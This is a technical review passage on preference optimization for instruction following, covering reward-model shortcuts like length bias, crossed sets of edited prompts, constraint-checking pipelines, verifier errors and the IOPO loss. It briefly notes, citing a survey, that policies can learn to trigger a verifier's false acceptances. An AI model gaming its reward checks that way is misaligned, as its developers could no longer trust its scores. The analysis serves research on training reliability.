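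Response-fixed pairs might still correct the model's choice indirectly. They reward a larger $M$, and once $M$ passes 1.5 the match part outweighs a length bonus of 3. But the incentive to increase $M$ is weak, because the loss on each pair is already 0.13 when $M = 1$ and only 0.05 when $M = 1.5$. Outweighing a bonus of 10 would require an $M$ above 5, where the loss is almost zero. The derivation also treats $A$, $B$ and $M$ as independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for all three, so training on response-fixed pairs could raise or lower the length bonus as a side effect.

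Li and colleagues compare the same two responses under an original instruction and an edited one. Each response satisfies only one of the instructions and wins under that one. They also use responses that satisfy both instructions, but only as winners. For example, if the original asks for 30 to 80 words and the edited version asks for 60 to 120, a 70-word answer beats a 100-word one under the original and a 40-word one under the edited version. A model that always ranks 70-word answers highest gets both comparisons right, so these pairs do less to stop a model from learning to judge responses without using the instruction.

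### Opposite labels that did not work

One experiment seems to contradict the derivation. Mao and colleagues took half the pairs in SHP, a public preference dataset, and made a copy of each with the opposite label. If the longer response had won, they added an instruction to the copy's prompt to be as short as possible; otherwise, they added one to be as long as possible. They then trained a reward model, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on the combined data.

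The response part still dominated, and it favored the responses that had originally lost. The model averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, while a model trained on the original data alone averaged 52.0. Mao and colleagues attribute this to length being easier to learn than the preferences in the original data.

The algebra shows how that could happen. Suppose the model has learned the easy, edited version of a pair well enough to favor the correct response by 4 points, but has learned nothing about the original version and scores the two responses equally there. Averaged over the two prompts, the response that should lose under the original prompt is ahead by 2 points. This is a response bias, even though the labels are balanced. The loss still pushes the bias towards zero, but the model can only remove it and keep its full lead on the edited version by learning the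 harder, original version.

Opposite labels should therefore work best when the two verdicts are about equally easy to learn. Replacing one word limit with another comes closer to this than adding a length instruction to a prompt that had none.

### Why each prompt should win half the time

The same reasoning applies to prompt-only shortcuts. Suppose 90% of the response-fixed pairs use a short answer, so the prompt with "under" wins 90% of the time. A model with no match part can set $A$ to $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2, and get 90% of the pairs right. Its average loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by guessing. If short and long answers are equally common, the best such a model can do is set $A = 0$, with a loss of 0.69, so any improvement has to come from the match part. A crossed set is always balanced this way, because each prompt wins with one response and loses with the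 other.

The balance has to hold for every feature of the prompt that a model could use, including its length, wording and number of constraints.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, derived a similar rule for text classifiers. If the data are already biased, small edits to existing examples can stop single words from predicting the label, but in practice the edits to each feature should change the label about half the time. The proof assumes that edits to different features, and the resulting label changes, are independent. They consider this unrealistic for human edits to language, and recommend the rule only as a guideline.

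Two datasets fit the rule. In edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median word appeared with a changed label 43% of the time, and almost no words still predicted the answer. In edited IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the reviews had about as many predictive words as before editing.

Every edit in a crossed set also reverses the verdict, but in opposite directions for the two responses, so no word in the prompt predicts the winner. A model could still learn a subtler rule. If an added sentence always reverses the verdict, as in Mao and colleagues' data, the model could learn to invert its usual preference whenever it sees such a sentence. Edits that don't change the verdict would help prevent this. For instance, changing "under 50 words" to "under 60 words" leaves the 40-word answer ahead of the 120-word one.

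### Why the edit should be small

The easiest way to make a response wrong for its prompt is to replace the prompt with an unrelated one. This teaches the model little about constraints, because the topic alone shows which prompt the response belongs to. Suppose a model already scores an answer about the sky 8 points higher under a question about the sky than under one about Roman roads. The loss on that pair is 0.0003. Learning to read the word limit might add 2 more points, but could reduce the loss by at most 0.0003. If the two prompts differ only in the limit, the same 2 points reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.13.

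This may also explain why reward models can appear sensitive to the prompt in one test and insensitive in another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a random prompt sharply lowered a response's score. Mao and colleagues tested a different model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and found that the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt stayed close to its original value when they substituted other prompts. Both results make sense if the match part of the score is mostly about topic, because replacing a question about the sky with one about Roman roads would lower the scores of both answers by a similar amount. Nobody ran both tests on the same model, so this is only a possible explanation.

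A small edit also leaves fewer irrelevant differences for a model to learn from. Rewriting a whole prompt to change its word limit may change its tone, its length or the order of its requirements too, and the model could learn to rely on any of these instead of the limit.

However, the edit has to be large enough to reverse the verdict. If "under 50 words" becomes "under 150 words", only the long answer paired with the old limit breaks its prompt. If that combination scores 0 and the other three score 1, the prompt part and the response part are each as large as the match part, even though every score is correct. Such data would partly justify a preference for short answers. The ideal edit changes few words but makes each response right for only one of the prompts.

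### When the match part is a surface cue

The double difference rules out shortcuts that use only the prompt or only the response, but a model can also take a shortcut that uses both. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies one called overlap bias. It measures overlap as the number of tokens that appear in both the prompt and the response, divided by the number of tokens in the response.

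In a crossed set, one prompt might require the word "ocean" and the other "desert", with each response containing one of the two words. A model that rewards word overlap between prompt and response gets every comparison right, but it gets every comparison wrong if the prompts forbid those words instead. Training on equal numbers of "include" and "avoid" constraints would make overlap useless on its own, so the model would have to distinguish the two kinds of instruction.

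A model could use a similar shortcut for length constraints, favoring the shorter answer when the number in the prompt is below 75 and the longer answer when it is above. It would choose correctly under both "under 50 words" and "at least 100 words" without checking either answer against the limit. New prompts asking for 10 to 25 words and for 30 to 50 words would expose the shortcut. Given answers of 20 and 45 words, the model would choose the 20-word answer both times, even though the second prompt requires the 45-word answer.

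## Editing a constraint and checking the labels

Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model write them. They also need to check the labels, because the model sometimes gets an edit wrong, and a mislabeled pair trains the policy to violate the prompt's requirements.

Li and colleagues describe the whole process in their work on Cross-Relational Preference Learning. They used DeepSeek v3.1, a large open-weight model, to edit the prompts and write the checking code, then trained smaller models on the results.

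### From one prompt to labeled pairs

Suppose a prompt asks for a friendly explanation of why the sky is blue that has at least 5 sentences and includes the word "sunlight". The pipeline has five steps.

1. DeepSeek lists the constraints that code can check, which here are the number of sentences and the word "sunlight". It leaves out the friendly tone.
2. The pipeline takes one constraint at a time, and DeepSeek rewrites the prompt so that only this constraint changes. "At least 5 sentences" might become "between 3 and 7 sentences".
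3. DeepSeek writes a short Python function for each constraint. The function must run without errors and get at least five of six test cases right, or DeepSeek writes a new one.
4. A model writes responses, and the functions check them against both prompts.
5. The pipeline pairs responses that got different verdicts and discards the rest.

A language model also writes the test cases in step 3, so a function and its tests can share a misreading of the constraint.

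With this edit, a 9-sentence answer satisfies only the original prompt, a 4-sentence answer satisfies only the edited one, and a 6-sentence answer satisfies both. This gives four kinds of pair, because the 9- and 6-sentence answers are each preferred to the 4-sentence answer under the original prompt, and the 4- and 6-sentence answers are each preferred to the 9-sentence answer under the edited one. A 2-sentence answer fails both prompts, so it appears in none of these pairs.

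Both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, so ordinary DPO can use these pairs, whereas IOPO also compares prompts. The 4-sentence answer is preferred in one pair and the 9-sentence answer in the other, so always favoring the longer or the shorter answer gets one of the two comparisons wrong.

### Which edits can reverse a verdict

Li and colleagues sort edits by how the sets of acceptable responses before and after the edit relate. In containment, one set lies inside the other because the edit tightened or loosened the constraint. In partial overlap, the sets share some responses, but each also has some of its own. Disjoint sets have no responses in common. The table shows possible edits to "at least 5 sentences" and the answer lengths, in sentences, that satisfy each version.

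| Relation | Edited constraint | Only the original | Only the edited version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (tighter) | at least 8 | 5 to 7 | none | 8 or more |
| Containment (looser) | at least 2 | none | 2 to 4 | 5 or more |
| Partial overlap | between 3 and 7 | 8 or more | 3 or 4 | 5 to 7 |
| Disjoint | at most 3 | 5 or more | 1 to 3 | none |

The edit reverses the verdict for any response in either "only" column. A crossed set needs a response from each of these columns, so it can come only from a partial-overlap or disjoint edit.

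A containment edit changes verdicts in only one direction. When "at least 5" becomes "at least 8", a 6-sentence answer goes from right to wrong, but no answer goes from wrong to right. A 9-sentence answer therefore ties with a 6-sentence one under the original prompt and beats it under the edited one. Loosening the minimum to 2 also never favors the shorter answer, since a 6-sentence answer beats a 3-sentence one under the original prompt and ties with it under the edited one. Containment edits to minimum lengths therefore teach a preference for long answers unless the data also include edits to maximum lengths.

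These edits would cause a different problem in response-fixed pairs, because the looser prompt would always be the preferred one. A model could sometimes identify the preferred prompt just by counting constraints. For example, DeepSeek tightens "reply in English" by keeping that constraint and adding "and use only lowercase letters", so the preferred prompt would be the one with fewer constraints.

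It isn't clear exactly how DeepSeek made the looser and disjoint edits, because the paper's appendix prints the instructions for tightening a constraint under all three headings, presumably by mistake.

### What the training improved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,000 pairs, built from either 433 IFEval prompts or 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training set. They compared their method with three other ways of building preference data. Rejection sampling pairs responses that pass the checks with responses that fail them. *From Complex to Simple* has a stronger model correct a weaker model's responses. AutoIF has a language model write both new instructions and the code that checks the responses.

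The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfied every constraint. The IFEval column covers 108 prompts the team held out from training, and the "edited prompts" column covers 200 prompts made by the same editing method. FollowBench includes soft constraints such as style, so a language model graded its responses. The average also includes the percentage of individual constraints satisfied on each test.

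| DPO training data | IFEval | IFBench | Edited prompts | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| *From Complex to Simple* | 74.1 | 27.6 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 43.5 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| Edited constraints, from IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 62.4 |
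| Edited constraints, from IFBench | 82.2 | 34.9 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 60.9 |

The method had the best average by a wide margin, but much of its lead comes from IFEval, where the training and test prompts use the same kinds of constraint. On IFBench, whose test constraints are new, the policy trained on IFEval improved from 26.5 to 32.0. AutoIF's policy reached 31.3, about two prompts fewer out of 294, and satisfied slightly more of the individual constraints (35.2% against 34.6%). These results are weak evidence that editing helps more than AutoIF with unfamiliar constraints.

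A breakdown by type of edit also suggests that the policy learned the original prompts better than it learned to follow changes to them. After training, it fully satisfied 90.7% of the original IFEval prompts but only 62.5% to 68.8% of the edited ones, depending on the type of edit. Before training, the figures were 71.2% and 50.0% to 58.8%. Scores rose more on the original prompts than on any type of edited prompt. Some edited prompts may be harder, or contain mistakes that make them impossible to satisfy. The samples also seem small. Every score for an edited type is a multiple of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 graded responses per type.

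For both AutoIF and *From Complex to Simple*, the paper reports an IFEval score of 74.1 in the main results but 84.1 in this breakdown. The reported averages are consistent only with 74.1, so that score is probably correct. If 84.1 were correct, the method's lead over these two on IFEval would shrink from 16.6 points to 6.6.

Other models and training methods gave broadly similar results. With DPO on IFEval data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 55.3 to 64.6, compared with 60.7 for AutoIF. With KTO, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.0, compared with 54.3 for AutoIF. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, already scored 89.4 on IFEval and scored 89.1 after training on IFEval data, but it gained 4 points on IFBench.

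### How much the stronger model contributed

DeepSeek wrote both the responses and the edits in these experiments, so the smaller models may have learned partly from a stronger model's answers. Li and colleagues also ran an online version, in which the policy wrote its own responses during training. DeepSeek still supplied the edits and the checking code.

The gain in the average fell by about half, from 9.6 to 4.7 points on Qwen and from 9.3 to 4.0 on Llama. Compared with the version that used DeepSeek's responses, the online Qwen policy's score fell from 90.7 to 76.9 on IFEval and from 56.5 to 49.5 on the edited prompts. Its IFBench score rose slightly, from 32.0 to 33.3, but Llama's fell from 36.4 to 27.6. The method still had a higher average than the other two online methods compared, UltraIF and SPAR, which both left Qwen below its starting average.

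The comparison with rejection sampling doesn't isolate the effect of editing. In the rejection-sampling data, DeepSeek wrote the winning responses and the policy under training wrote the losing ones, so the policy could lower its loss by imitating DeepSeek's style without getting any better at following constraints. In the edited data, DeepSeek wrote both sides of each pair, which removes this shortcut. The method's 9-point lead over rejection sampling may therefore come partly from the matched authorship. Rejection sampling with DeepSeek on both sides would have separated the effect of editing from the effect of authorship.

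### When the checker is wrong

Li and colleagues tested their checking code by collecting a response to each of the 108 IFEval test prompts and comparing three verifiers with IFEval's official checks. Of these responses, 81 passed the official checks and 27 failed. They also trained a policy on data from each verifier.

| Verifier | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | IFEval after training |
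|---|---|---|---|
| One function per constraint | 15 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 85.4 |
| One function for the whole prompt | 34 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 84.0 |
| Language model as judge | 29 of 81 | 4 of 27 | 80.8 |

(The 85.4 is lower than the 90.7 in the main results, and the paper does not explain why.)

The number of errors a verifier makes does not predict how much it harms training. The judge made 33 errors and the whole-prompt function made 34, but the policy trained with the judge scored 3.2 points lower. This could be because only the judge accepted incorrect responses, and a false acceptance can make a bad response a winner. With one training run per verifier, the evidence is only suggestive.

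*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, similarly found that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may make it stop improving or collapse. That danger is smaller when the responses are fixed in advance, because the policy can't learn to produce new responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. It would be greater in the online version.

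False rejections also matter when prompts change. If the constraint changes from "at least 5 sentences" to "between 3 and 7", a faulty function might reject a 6-sentence answer under the original prompt. The pipeline would treat that answer as acceptable only under the edited prompt and could rank it below a 9-sentence answer under the original prompt, even though both satisfy the original constraint. In the test above, 15 of the 42 responses that the per-constraint functions rejected were correct.

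*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that a failed check is reliable evidence of a bad response, while a passed check is much weaker evidence of a good one. The two assumptions are compatible. A response that breaks a constraint is wrong, and one that passes every check may still be wrong in ways nobody checked. But a failed check shows that a constraint was broken only if the checking code is correct, and DeepSeek's code was often too strict.

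Soft constraints need a judge model. Li and colleagues avoid needing one by editing only constraints that code can check. *VerIF* (2025) found that code was more accurate on hard constraints and a judge model was more accurate on soft ones, so using each for its own kind of constraint worked best. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that adding code checks to a reward made it less likely to rank a response above one that satisfied more of the checkable constraints. The reward still needed model-based scores for meaning and usefulness.

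### Why disjoint edits may help most

Li and colleagues removed one type of edit at a time and retrained Qwen. The IFEval score fell from 90.7 to 85.9 without tighter edits, to 84.7 without looser ones, to 84.3 without partially overlapping ones and to 82.9 without disjoint ones.

The argument for small edits is about the wording of the prompt, so it is compatible with disjoint edits, which completely change the set of acceptable responses. Replacing "at least 5 sentences" with "at most 3 sentences" changes only a few words, but every response that satisfies one prompt fails the other.

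Disjoint edits are also less vulnerable to false rejections. An answer with at most 3 sentences can't also have at least 5, so accepting it under one prompt shows that it fails the other. When the constraints partly overlap, the verifier must also correctly reject the answer under the other prompt, and its rejections were less reliable than its acceptances in the verifier test. This may partly explain why disjoint edits helped, though nobody has tested it.

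The ranking is uncertain because disjoint edits and partial overlap differ by only 1.4 points, or about 6 of the 432 responses graded in each test. Containment edits can't form crossed sets, but removing them also lowered the score by 5 to 6 points, so crossed sets are not the only useful data. Containment edits may help a policy learn exactly where a limit falls. Within partial overlap, dropping any one of the four kinds of pair, including the two in which the winner satisfies both prompts, lowered the score by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

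Changing only one constraint may also make training less effective. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with several checkable constraints. With four constraints and winners that satisfied all of them, the policy scored 79.2 on IFEval when the losers satisfied one constraint, 77.4 when they satisfied two and 74.1 when they satisfied three. Editing a single constraint also produces losers that break only one. However, Kim and colleagues' losers never won under another prompt, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen in a crossed set. They also found that mixing large and small gaps between winners and losers sometimes worked better than using only large ones, which suggests that single-constraint edits could complement other data.

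### Edits that produce bad labels

Some edits reword a constraint without changing which responses satisfy it, such as replacing "at least 5 sentences" with "no fewer than 5 sentences". Li and colleagues tell DeepSeek not to make such edits. If DeepSeek makes one anyway, accurate checks give every response the same result under both prompts, so the edit yields no pairs. An inaccurate check could still create a false difference.

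Other edits contradict a requirement elsewhere in the prompt. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, had a language model generate its constraints and people review them. In one case, the model required the whole response to be a valid JSON object and to end with a period, which is impossible. The reviewers changed the first requirement so that the response only had to contain a JSON object. In another case, the model allowed only one tool call for a task that needed two.

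Code can catch the first kind of contradiction, because no response passes both checks, but it would miss a conflict with the task itself. A pipeline that checks only the number of tool calls would accept a response that made one call and left the job unfinished, and could label it better than one that made two calls and finished. Li and colleagues tell DeepSeek to keep each edit consistent with the rest of the prompt, but their functions can't verify this for soft constraints or for the task.

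A response can also satisfy only some of its constraints. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues, points out that when developers choose pairs by the number of constraints satisfied, the preferred response may break a constraint that the rejected one satisfies. Suppose one response satisfies the word limit and the format but omits a required keyword, while another includes the keyword but breaks the other two constraints. The first is preferred because it satisfies more constraints, so the policy learns to prefer a response without the keyword.

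Li and colleagues avoid this for the constraints they check. The winner satisfies all of those constraints in this prompt, and the loser satisfies all of those in the other prompt, so the loser fails here only because of the edited constraint. But they don't check everything. Even if both answers about the sky include the word "sunlight", the one with the right number of sentences could be unfriendly or get the physics wrong.

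Training on winners that satisfy only some constraints doesn't always do much harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with four constraints, winners that satisfied three and losers that satisfied none gave an IFEval score of 79.0, almost the same as winners that satisfied all four and losers that satisfied one. The gap between the two responses mattered more than whether the winner was perfect. But the policy still learns from responses that violate a constraint, which is a drawback if the aim is to satisfy them all.

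### Changing the prompt only to get a worse response

Several methods also edit the prompt, but only to generate a second response. They then train on both responses under one of the two prompts, so neither response is preferred under the other prompt. This can teach a policy to satisfy a constraint, but the data doesn't correct one that produces the preferred kind of response regardless of the prompt.

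In an early example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model summarized news articles with and without an instruction to censor names and places. Butcher then trained the model to prefer the censored summary when given the prompt without the instruction. This changed the model's default as intended, and the average number of names and places in a summary fell from 4.37 to 0.20. But the new default also partly overrode explicit requests. When asked for full names, the trained model included only 1.78 on average, far fewer than the original model gave without being asked.

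Butcher also trained a model to ignore the instruction. The training prompt included the request for full names, but the preferred response was a summary generated without that request. The average fell from 1.78 to 0.32 when users asked for full names. This could help block harmful instructions, but it is the opposite of training a model to follow its prompt.

Butcher assumed without checking that each response followed its styling instruction, which was risky for vague requests. Training on responses to a prompt that asked for unbiased answers lowered the model's score on BBQ, a test of social bias where higher is better, from 61.7% to 59.4%. Its score on a common-sense test fell from 81.8% to 61.4%. Using deliberately biased responses as the rejected examples instead raised the BBQ score to 66.9%. Butcher suggests that the model had difficulty following an abstract instruction to be unbiased.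 The tests were small, with 1,000 examples each.

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prompts with many constraints. The policy splits a prompt into constraints, drops 30% of them and answers both the full and the reduced prompt. DPO then trains on the full prompt, with the response to the full prompt as the winner and the response to the reduced prompt as the loser. Huang and colleagues remove pairs with identical responses but don't check whether the loser breaks a dropped constraint. For example, the loser may be under 200 words even if the reduced prompt left out that limit.

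The method still worked without a stronger model. On CFBench, a test of complex instructions, the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct satisfied completely rose from 24% to 32%. The team also used the edited prompt to give some tokens more weight in training, based on the ratio between the policy's uncertainty about each token under the full prompt and under the reduced one. Without this weighting, the share was 28%.

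Huang and colleagues also tried replacing constraints with their opposites, which is close to a disjoint edit. This did worse than dropping them, fully satisfying 28% of CFBench prompts compared with 34%. It also lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general helpfulness, from 21.1 to 18.9, while dropping constraints raised it to 23.4. They think the opposite constraints produced responses too different from the winners to be useful.

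The two methods use the edited response differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict the result that disjoint edits helped most. Li and colleagues verify that the response to the opposite constraint correctly answers its own prompt, and they use it as the preferred response for that prompt. Huang and colleagues only use it as the rejected response, so the model can learn to rely on any other difference between the two responses as a shortcut. They also edit several constraints at once and never check the results.

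*CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on planning tasks. Its DPO version trains the model, under the full prompt, to prefer a correct plan written with the constraints in the prompt over a random plan written without them. It doesn't check that the rejected plan is wrong. On BlocksWorld, where a model plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, Qwen3-8B reached 53.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 51.4% for DPO on correct and incorrect plans that were both written under the full prompt. Accuracy began to fall at 3,200 pairs, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the model's own plans.

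Their main method uses reinforcement learning and goes beyond generating a worse response. It evaluates the same response with and without the constraints in the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how much the policy's output probabilities change when the constraints, $C$, are missing from the prompt. This term would be 0 for a policy that ignored the constraints.

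The term rewards any sensitivity to the constraints, so a policy that reliably did the opposite of what they required would also earn a high reward from it. The task reward has to teach the policy to follow them. Accuracy on BlocksWorld rose from 73.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 77.2% when the term's weight was $\alpha = 0.001$, but fell far below 73.8% when it was $\alpha = 0.01$. Accuracy also fell, to 70.4%, when the edit deleted the goal instead of the constraints.

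The rules of BlocksWorld are the same in every problem, so a policy could improve by memorizing them. TravelPlanner is a better test of whether a policy uses the prompt, because each request has its own budget and preferences. On 180 TravelPlanner test requests, 56.1% of the plans from Qi and colleagues' policy satisfied every requirement, compared with 45.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When they tested the same policy on TripCraft, a harder set of travel tasks, 25.7% of its plans met all of the user's explicit constraints, compared with 21.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Only 1.1% of its plans satisfied every requirement, including common-sense ones such as a workable schedule.

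## Training on prompts and responses together

A crossed set can train a policy directly, without a reward model. Ordinary DPO does this with same-prompt pairs, where a term that is impractical to compute cancels out of the loss. The term does not cancel in a response-fixed pair, but it does when a single comparison includes all four combinations in a crossed set. Zhang and colleagues built IOPO (input-output preference optimization) on that comparison.

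### A term that only sometimes cancels

Let $g(x,y)$ be the change in the log probability of response $y$ under prompt $x$ since training began. The identity behind DPO then reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses to $x$, so it is large for prompts on which those responses tend to get high rewards. It depends only on the prompt, which makes it a prompt part in the earlier decomposition.

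Let $x_1$ be "under 50 words" and $x_2$ "at least 100 words", let $y_1$ be the 40-word answer and $y_2$ the 120-word one, and write $g_{12}$ for $g(x_1,y_2)$, and so on. In a same-prompt pair, $\log Z(x_1)$ cancels, as in ordinary DPO:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2) = \beta\,(g_{11} - g_{12})$$

In a response-fixed pair, the rewards contain different terms, and their difference remains:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_1) = \beta\,(g_{11} - g_{21}) + \beta\,\big(\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big)$$

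In the double difference over a crossed set, each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both terms cancel:

$$r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1) = \beta\,(g_{11} + g_{22} - g_{12} - g_{21})$$

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose these two answers are the only possible ones, $\beta$ is 1, and an answer earns 2 points if it meets the length requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The reference model writes the short answer 90% of the time when the prompt says "under 50 words" and 80% of the time when it says "at least 100 words". Then $\log Z$ is 1.91 for the upper limit and 0.82 for the minimum. The table describes the policy that best trades off reward against drift from the reference model, which is the policy DPO trains toward.

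| Comparison | Lead in reward | Lead computed without $\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40-word answer, both prompts | 2 | 0.91 |
| 120-word answer, both prompts | 2 | 3.09 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

Leaving out $\log Z$ makes the best possible policy seem to have learned one pair far better than the other. The errors for the two pairs are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount still affects comparisons between prompts, so the policy's probabilities alone can't determine how the reward for a fixed response compares across prompts.

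Developers can still drop the term and train on $-\log \sigma(\beta(g_{11} - g_{21}))$. This makes the 40-word answer more likely under the prompt it satisfies than under the other. The goal is sensible, but the loss no longer follows from the argument that justifies DPO. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, raise this objection to methods for image models and train on crossed sets instead.

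Two other methods keep a term for the prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) trains on single responses, so the prompt term doesn't cancel and the method has to learn it explicitly. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) compares the joint probability of a prompt and its response with that of another prompt and its response. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way beat one trained with DPO by 5.2 points in win rate on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue.

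Their pairs match prompts at random and have different responses, so they are not response-fixed. If the response were fixed, training on the joint probability would let the model lower its loss by making the preferred prompt more probable, whatever the response. In a crossed set, the prompt probabilities would cancel.

### IOPO's loss, and a simpler form of it

Zhang and colleagues treat a crossed set as a contest between two groups. One group holds the matched combinations, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, and the other holds the mismatched ones. They add up the rewards in each group and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals:

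$$P(\text{matched} \succ \text{mismatched}) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) - r(x_1,y_2) - r(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

After substituting the DPO identity, Zhang and colleagues write the quantity inside the sigmoid as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Pi_1 + \Pi_2)$, where

$$\Pi_1 = \beta\big[(g_{11} - g_{12}) + (g_{11} - g_{21})\big], \qquad \Pi_2 = \beta\big[(g_{22} - g_{21}) + (g_{22} - g_{12})\big]$$

In each line, they call the left-hand difference the "output" preference because only the response changes, and the right-hand difference the "input" preference because only the prompt changes. This suggests that the model learns something about prompts from this loss, in addition to what it already learns about responses from DPO.

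But the two output terms add up to $g_{11} - g_{12} + g_{22} - g_{21}$, and the two input terms add up to $g_{11} - g_{21} + g_{22} - g_{12}$. These are the same four numbers with the same signs. Half the total is one copy of the double difference, so the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma(d_1 + d_2), \qquad d_1 = \beta\,(g_{11} - g_{12}), \quad d_2 = \beta\,(g_{22} - g_{21})$$

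Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the ordinary DPO margins, which measure how far the correct response leads under each prompt. Ordinary DPO on the same crossed set would give the loss $-\log \sigma(d_1) - \log \sigma(d_2)$. IOPO differs only in adding the margins before applying the sigmoid.

### What coupling the margins changes

Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the pair's margin, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. IOPO gives its two margins, $d_1$ and $d_2$, the same weight, $\sigma(-(d_1 + d_2))$.

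| Margins $d_1$, $d_2$ | Weights with separate losses | Weights with the coupled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2, 2 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| −1, 5 | 0.73, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 |

Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the two losses produce the same update, and two separate response-fixed losses on the same crossed set produce it too. All three approaches raise the probabilities of the matched combinations and lower those of the mismatched ones. Their updates begin to differ only as the margins grow.

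When the margins grow together, the gradient of the coupled loss shrinks sooner than that of the loss on separate pairs. For equal margins, the coupled loss equals half the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta$ doubled. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, so part of any difference between IOPO and separate pairs might come from an effective $\beta$ of 0.2. Running DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ would test this.

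When the margins differ, the coupled loss can do little to correct a failure on one prompt. The bottom row uses the leads from the earlier example of a reward model with a length bonus of 3. The policy has moved the wrong way under "under 50 words", and separate losses give that prompt about 40 times the weight that IOPO does. Liu and colleagues instead keep the losses separate and add a small penalty for the squared difference between the margins. With a length bonus of $B$, the margins differ by $2B$, so the penalty acts directly on this bias, which does not affect the coupled loss.

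Like ordinary DPO, all of these losses let the preferred response become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three options. Training on a preference between two of them can lower the probability of both, which makes the third more likely even though it never appeared in the data.

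The effect can be harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". It cites earlier work that links the problem to pairs of similar responses. Small edits to a prompt tend to produce similar responses, so crossed sets may be especially prone to it. The coupled loss also constrains the probabilities less than separate losses do, because all four can fall while the double difference grows. Liu and colleagues guard against this by adding a term that rewards keeping each preferred response at least as likely as it was before training. Zhang and colleagues use no such term, and report benchmark scores but not how the probabilities changed.

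### The TRACE data

Zhang and colleagues trained on TRACE, a set of 119,345 prompts with an average of 4.4 constraints each. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, wrote the prompts by adding constraints to simple instructions. There are 26 kinds of constraint, including word limits, output formats, tone and role-play. The same model then answered each prompt and rated its own answer, and the team kept only answers with a perfect score. Human annotators verified the 1,042 test prompts but not the training prompts.

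To build a crossed set, the team gave Qwen2-72B a prompt and its answer and told it to change the constraints so that the answer would no longer comply. They chose at random, with equal probability, whether to tell it to add, delete or revise constraints. The model then answered the new prompt, and the team kept only answers with a perfect rating. Finally, the model checked whether the four combinations of prompt and answer made sense together.

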